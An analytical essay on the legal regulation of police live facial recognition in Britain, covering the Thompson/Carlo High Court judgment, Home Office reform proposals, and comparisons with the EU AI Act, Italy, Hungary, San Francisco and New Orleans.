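- where specific intelligence indicates that a wanted person is likely to be at a particular place

The claimants argued that this left officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom to use the cameras, and that the interference was therefore not in accordance with the law. They made the same argument about free expression and assembly. According to Inforrm, Carlo had a personal stake in the case because she had stayed away from protests and public events where police used the technology.

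On 21 April 2026 Lord Justice Holgate and Mrs Justice Farbey dismissed the claim. They found that the policy's limits on purpose, watchlists and locations worked together to prevent arbitrary decisions. The claimants had objected to a phrase that let the Met use "operational experience" to choose hotspots. The judges read this as the organisation's knowledge, applied alongside crime data, rather than one officer's hunch. They also gave weight to the assessment officers must make before every deployment, which has to cover the risk of deterring lawful protest.

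The judges excluded large parts of Carlo's statements or gave them no weight. They accepted that she had experience of watching deployments, but held that she had taken on the role of an advocate and that much of what she wrote was opinion. They also refused to admit expert reports by a Professor Utley on how much of London the policy covered and how well the technology worked, because these did not help to decide whether the policy was lawful. Big Brother Watch still cites its expert evidence for the claim about "the vast majority of the city". The court neither endorsed that claim nor found it false.

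### What the judges did not decide

Nobody asked the court for a ban. Thompson and Carlo left principle and proportionality out of their claim. They also did not dispute that the police had the power to use live facial recognition, or object to its use at major events or in security operations as such. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, in *Just saying…5 things the High Court in the Thompson case thinks*, stress that the judges dealt only with the issues put to them. Mark Rowley, the Met's Commissioner, was entitled to call the result a victory, but we can learn little from it about whether Carlo is right that live use can never be justified.

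Carlo's complaint about permissive definitions is about breadth, while the case was about clarity. A policy that let police scan every street in London every day would be broad but very clear. The judges said that the breadth of a power does not decide whether it meets the test, provided that the rules constrain how officers use it. To challenge breadth directly, the claimants would have had to argue that the Met's use was unnecessary or disproportionate. They may have avoided this argument because Bridges had lost on it, though the two deployments he challenged were tiny compared with the Met's current use.

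The case also did not test whether officers follow the policy. The Met is supposed to draw up a new watchlist for each deployment, but the claimants pointed to two lists of identical size as a sign that it had reused one at different places. According to Inforrm, the court accepted that this might have happened but treated it as a question about how officers had applied the policy, which was outside the claim. Page also regretted that the claimants barely pressed the equality argument that had succeeded in Bridges.

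In Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*, Carlo said that the cameras "should be reserved for the most serious cases" and that the appeal would seek to achieve this. This is a much more modest aim than the one she gave the Lords in 2021. It may only reflect the limits of what a court can order, since judges cannot ban a technology that Parliament has not legislated on. But even this aim would be hard to achieve on the grounds she had argued, because if she won, the Met would have to make its policy more precise but would not necessarily have to narrow it.

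On the same page, Thompson says he has decided to appeal, and Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* reported that Carlo planned to join him. In June 2026, Crowdfunder's *STOP mass facial recognition surveillance* showed £88,851 from 3,366 supporters and was accepting donations for the appeal and the wider campaign until the 25th. It is unclear whether the Court of Appeal has since given permission to appeal.

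### The case for an Act

Most of Carlo's objections to codes and police policies would not apply to a strict statute. Parliament, rather than the police, would set the limits, police forces could not change them, and a regulator could have the power to stop a deployment. Big Brother Watch itself points out that specific legislation already governs DNA and fingerprints.

The history of DNA and custody photographs gives Carlo good reason to distrust police policies, but less reason to think that legislation can't work. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain's practice of keeping the DNA profiles of unconvicted people indefinitely. Parliament responded with the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, and police deleted more than a million profiles. The High Court held in 2012 that the Met's policy of keeping custody photographs of unconvicted people was unlawful, but Parliament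 passed no comparable Act, and years later forces still held millions of such images. The parallel with live facial recognition is imperfect because the 2012 Act limits what police keep, whereas Carlo objects to the scan itself.

The Home Office opened its *Consultation on a new legal framework* on 4 December 2025. According to the trade body techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework*, the Home Office asked whether police should be allowed to use these technologies only when the harm is sufficiently serious, who should authorise their use, when police could search passport and immigration records, and what a new oversight body should do. These sensible questions closely match Carlo's complaints. Weeks earlier, she had told the Joint Committee that ministers had been "asleep at the wheel" because five years had passed since Bridges.

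The consultation was about how to regulate live facial recognition, not whether to use it. Jones (2025), in *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement*, told Parliament that the government wanted to support its adoption with a clearer legal framework. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office announced more investment in the technology in January 2026, before the consultation had closed. Big Brother Watch feared that the expansion had already been decided. Each new facial recognition van makes a strict law harder to pass, although ministers could reply that a consultation on rules does not oblige them to stop buying equipment.

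Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel, argues that putting the detail in secondary legislation rather than in the Act would make the law easier to adapt. This is reasonable, since the technology changes faster than Parliament legislates. But ministers could then define words like "hotspot" and "serious" in secondary legislation, which Parliament can usually only accept or reject whole. Carlo's complaint about permissive definitions would then apply to ministers instead of chief constables.

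In January 2026, an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill offered a smaller step than a ban. It would have made police pause live facial recognition at protests and public assemblies, but not on high streets, until Parliament had approved a new statutory code. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Doocey called it "modest and practical", and said the code would set out when surveillance was justified, how police compiled watchlists and what redress people had when things went wrong. The pause made the amendment stronger than an ordinary promise of a code, because police could not have kept using the technology at these events while they waited for the rules.

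### What the government now proposes

The plan the Home Office announced on 4 November 2026 partly answers Carlo's objections. Ministers would consult the new watchdog when developing the police code, which all forces would have to follow. The watchdog could seek injunctions, so campaigners would no longer be the only ones likely to sue. The Home Office also promises to merge the existing oversight roles into the watchdog, which should make it harder for regulators to leave a problem to each other.

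The plan is much weaker on breadth. The announcement says a specific law would ensure police use the technology only when officers believe wanted people "could be present in an area", but that could be true of almost any busy town centre. The third category in the Met's current policy is far stricter because it requires specific intelligence that someone is likely to be at a particular place. If the Act adopts the looser wording without a high threshold for the seriousness of the offence, it could turn the Met's present practice into national law with better supervision.

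Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, is more hopeful and sees the proposals as an important step. But in his statement of 17 November he also asked what would go in the Act and what in the code, how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise.

The answers should come in the Police Reform Bill, which the 2026 King's Speech announced. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reported that the bill would include provisions on facial recognition. The government had not yet laid the bill before Parliament when Webster made his statement. In April, Big Brother Watch had said it was encouraged by the promise of a legal framework but alarmed that ministers were also committing to a fivefold increase in the technology.

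## The EU AI Act and San Francisco as models

British campaigners often cite two foreign laws as models for a British ban. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in May 2019, and the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits most live use by police. Carlo herself has praised San Francisco's ban, but the detailed case for copying the EU's law comes mainly from her organisation.

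In *Facial recognition cameras are eroding our civil liberties*, published by TIME on 17 May, days after San Francisco's vote, Carlo (2019) called "the ban in Silicon Valley" commendable. Around the same time, she told The Sun that live facial recognition would turn citizens into "walking ID cards". Her words, as quoted on Big Brother Watch's *San Francisco bans police facial recognition* (2019), do not mention the city. Griff Ferris, then the group's legal and policy officer, went further on the same page, saying that police use was "fundamentally incompatible with human rights".

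When Carlo asked for "an EU-style AI Act" in October 2025, she was referring to AI in general. Big Brother Watch compared Britain's rules on live facial recognition with Europe's in its consultation response of February 2026. Its allies make the same comparison, and Privacy International's *Toward Regulation* calls Britain "an outlier". Big Brother Watch goes further and claims that Britain "stands alone" among liberal democracies in allowing widespread facial recognition without controls. That claim is too strong, because British police face some controls and the same response describes American immigration agents scanning people's faces in the street.

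### What Article 5 prohibits

The Act's term is real-time remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition. Article 5 prohibits law enforcement from using it in places open to the public unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these are:

- a targeted search for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
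- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying people suspected of offences listed in Annex II of the Act, or carrying out a sentence for one, if the offence has a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country

Annex II includes terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, grievous bodily injury, armed or organised robbery, and trafficking in people, drugs or weapons. The four-year test is based on the longest sentence the law allows, not the one a suspect is likely to get.

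Police can rely on these exceptions only if their member state chooses to allow live use and passes a national law specifying the purposes and offences. They then need prior authorisation for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision binds them. In an urgent case they can start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours. If the application is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system, though in an emergency they can register it later.

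The EU amended the Act in July 2026 without loosening any of this. It added bans to Article 5 on AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the EU did not roll back anything already in force. The EU did postpone the main duties for high-risk systems, which now start in December 2027 for standalone systems. The delay affects retrospective facial recognition, which the Act mostly regulates as high-risk rather than banning.

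### A hotspot deployment under these rules

Suppose the Met parks a van on a shopping street because the area is a crime hotspot, and loads a watchlist of about 16,000 people, the size given in Deccan Herald's *Has Britain gone too far with its digital controls*. The list includes a murder suspect, a burglar, a persistent shoplifter, a driver who missed a court date and a missing teenager. The Act would rule out this deployment at the outset, because Britain has no specific law permitting it. Suppose, then, that Parliament had passed a law allowing every use the EU allows.

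The missing teenager could stay on the list if the search for her was properly targeted. The exception for threats would not justify including anyone else, because three years of crime data can show that violence is common in an area, but not that a specific attack is imminent.

The murder suspect passes the third test. The shoplifter fails because theft isn't in Annex II, even though its maximum sentence in England, seven years, is above the four-year threshold. Burglary has an even longer maximum and isn't in the annex either. The driver also fails. So in England, nearly all the filtering comes from the list of offences and very little from the sentence threshold. By contrast, the Met's policy, as quoted by Big Brother Watch, defines serious crime as any recordable offence for which an adult could get a year in prison.

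The Act would not allow the deployment even without the burglar, the shoplifter and the driver. It permits live use only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual", and whoever authorises it must have objective evidence or clear indications that it is necessary and proportionate. The time, the area and the people sought must be limited to what is strictly necessary. A hotspot score for a street is not evidence that the murder suspect will be there. The Met could not use the 24-hour rule either, because it plans these deployments in advance.

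If an informant said that the suspect would be on that street on Friday evening, a judge might well approve the van. This would resemble the Met's existing category for deployments based on specific intelligence, but with outside approval. The cameras would still scan the same Friday crowd, and Euronews' *The EU wants to make facial recognition history* (2023) raised this objection to a serious-crime exception. The Act would make such scans much rarer, but it would not impose the ban Carlo asked for in 2021.

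The Act also sets no maximum size for a watchlist, so a police force might ask to scan the whole West End for every murder suspect in London, arguing that one of them is bound to turn up. A strict judge would refuse, but a lenient one could use the Act's wording to justify approval.

### What Big Brother Watch would add

In its response, Big Brother Watch treats the EU rules as a minimum and sets out further conditions for using live facial recognition in case Parliament rejects a ban.

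| Issue | EU AI Act | Big Brother Watch's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects | Annex II offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years | "Qualifying offences" under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984: sexual, violent, terrorism and burglary offences |
| Victims | Searches for certain victims allowed | No searches for victims, witnesses or associates |
| Link to the place | Area limited to what is strictly necessary | Specific intelligence connecting the person to the location |
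| Other methods | Live use must be strictly necessary | Police must exhaust all other options before adding someone to a watchlist |
| Private use | Left to data protection law | Explicit ban on mass use in places open to the public |

The intelligence requirement would rule out the West End request, because police would need a reason to expect each person there. The rule on other methods addresses a gap, since police can at present add someone to a watchlist without having visited their home address. But taken literally, having to try "all" other options could mean weeks of enquiries while a dangerous suspect remained free. Big Brother Watch accepts that urgency matters, so a requirement to try reasonable alternatives first would probably serve its purpose better.

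The group also wants to stop police from using one person suspected of a serious offence to justify a deployment and then adding people wanted for minor offences. It wants the Act to name the offences so that a later government could not widen police use just by raising maximum sentences.

Some of Big Brother Watch's terms are inconsistent. Its qualifying offences include burglary, which Annex II leaves out, so its list is less strict than the minimum it set. It also suggests limiting live use to people who could expect at least four years in prison, to match the EU, but this would be stricter than the EU's test, which depends only on the maximum sentence. The group originally excluded searches for victims, but in June 2026 it signed the joint statement that would allow searches for some of them.

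For shops, Europe's enforcement of data protection law is a more relevant example than the AI Act. British and EU data protection law have the same origin, but Spain's regulator fined a supermarket chain €2.52 million for using facial recognition, while Facewatch escaped a penalty in Britain.

### Italy and Hungary

Italy shows how much the Act leaves to national governments. Its council of ministers approved a decree on police use of AI on 4 August 2026. For preventive use, a public prosecutor can authorise real-time identification for up to 15 days at a time, in a defined area and for specified people, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*. Police must build a separate database for each purpose. Use in investigations needs a judge's authorisation instead, as noze's *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026) explains. Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary, which supports the government's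 view that they count as a judicial authority, but some members of the governing majority had wanted a judge to authorise preventive use as well. Britain would also have to decide who is independent enough to approve a deployment.

The fiercest dispute was over an earlier draft that would have let police collect the biometric data of everyone passing through sensitive places, such as squares and stadiums, and store it for seven days in case someone committed a crime. *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026) reported that the European Commission responded by restating the prohibition on real-time use. The data protection authority also objected. According to noze, the final text allows police to store images for seven days but to run facial recognition only after a confirmed offence.

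That is a real improvement, but it also shows how a government can restrict live scanning and still build a system for identifying people in a crowd soon afterwards. The rules on unauthorised live use also left a gap, because police must delete the data unless they obtained it lawfully "on another legal basis", which the decree does not define. By 1 October Italy had switched on real-time facial recognition, according to *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026).

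Hungary is a harder test of whether the Act can restrain a government that wants to use the technology against a minority. In 2025 its parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned Pride events, which Big Brother Watch calls a breach of Article 5. Attending a banned march is clearly not an Annex II offence, so the legal question is mainly whether the identification happens in real time. The Act counts short delays as real time to stop police from evading the rule by waiting. But if officers compare photographs days later, the prohibition on live use does not apply, and opponents have to rely on other law.

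Budapest Pride went ahead that June and drew a huge crowd despite the threat of identification. But many people came to defy the ban, so the turnout is weak evidence of how cameras affect an ordinary protest.

### Disagreement over copying the Act

The European Parliament had wanted a total ban, but member states pushed for more freedom for their police. Amnesty International's *EU* called the compromise "a hugely missed opportunity". *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), from the digital rights network EDRi, similarly describes a ban in principle whose wide exceptions may help to legitimise live use. Statewatch also warns against copying the Act. Liberty nevertheless supports a British model inspired by it.

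Their disagreement is partly about what each group compares the Act with. The Act is weaker than an unconditional ban and could make live facial recognition respectable in countries that had never used it, but its rules would drastically cut the Met's current use. The legitimising effect matters less in Britain, where police already use the technology on a large scale, so Liberty's position seems stronger for anyone who doubts that Parliament will pass a ban. Carlo can still object that exceptions tend to grow.

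Criticism also comes from the other side. In *Live Facial Recognition for Law Enforcement*, Gikay (2023) argued that the EU should learn from British police practice. Britain has more experience of live deployments, but because its rules are loose, that experience cannot show whether strict rules would prevent police from catching dangerous people.

### What San Francisco banned

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, passed an ordinance on 14 May 2019. The ordinance prohibits city departments, including the police, from obtaining or using facial recognition or information derived from it. It also required them to seek the board's approval for other surveillance technology.

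The ordinance is broader than Carlo's proposed ban because it covers retrospective searches as well as live cameras. A detective could not compare a CCTV image of a murderer with custody photographs, a use Carlo was willing to accept under legislation. But the ordinance is also narrower, because it does not bind private businesses or federal agencies, including those at the airport. A shop in San Francisco could therefore run the kind of system that Big Brother Watch wants to outlaw in Britain. Portland, Oregon, is a closer model on this point, because in 2020 it also banned private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public.

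The ordinance was so broad that it covered city staff's phones, which their owners could unlock with their faces, and the supervisors had to amend it within months to allow such devices. Reporters discovered in 2024 that San Francisco police had also got around it by asking other agencies to run facial recognition searches for them. A British ban would need to cover requests to outside bodies, or police forces could do the same.

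Proposition E, which San Francisco voters approved in March 2024, weakened the oversight around the ban. It let police try new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy to the supervisors, and made it easier for them to use drones and install public cameras. It did not repeal the facial recognition ban outright, but it is less clear whether the looser rules could cover cameras and drones with facial recognition built in, and therefore how complete the ban still is in 2026.

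Critics objected to San Francisco's approach from the start. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposes bans on facial recognition and prefers rules against particular abuses. A Washington Post editorial, reprinted in the Star Tribune as *San Francisco action on facial-recognition technology goes too far*, was more sympathetic. It supported acting before the technology became entrenched, but called for time to work out when police should be able to use it: "Call it a pause, not a ban." Two months later, Carlo made a similar call for a moratorium.

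### Stopping a system already in use

Dubal (2019), in *San Francisco was right to ban facial recognition*, defended the ordinance as a pre-emptive response to a technology the city did not yet use. British police already use it. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports 8.6 million faces scanned in a year, up from 4.7 million the year before. Big Brother Watch's figure for 2025 is lower, at about 7 million, but both figures show live use on a scale that San Francisco never had.

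The difference affects the politics of a ban more than the principle. Unlike San Francisco's supervisors, British ministers would have to explain which arrests from live facial recognition they were giving up, and the Met could name people it had caught and say it expected to miss others like them in future. San Francisco's experience also doesn't show what happens to crime when police lose live facial recognition, because its police didn't have it before the ban. A British halt could produce that evidence if some areas stopped before others and researchers compared them.

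New Orleans is a better guide to how a ban fares under pressure. The city banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, then allowed it for investigating violent crime in July 2022. Virginia also passed a near-total ban on local police use, then replaced it a year later with a law permitting use under conditions. *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (Tracol, 2025) describes a mixture of bans, moratoriums and more nuanced rules across the United States. These reversals show that a ban passed by one legislature is easy for the next to undo, and Parliament could repeal a British one just as freely. They don't show that the bans were wrong, since fear of crime can also push politicians into bad decisions.

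In 2025 it emerged that New Orleans police had also been receiving live alerts from a private network of facial recognition cameras, an arrangement the city's rules were not written to address. A British ban that applied only to police cameras would leave the same gap, because Facewatch already runs live systems in shops and can send photographs to the police.
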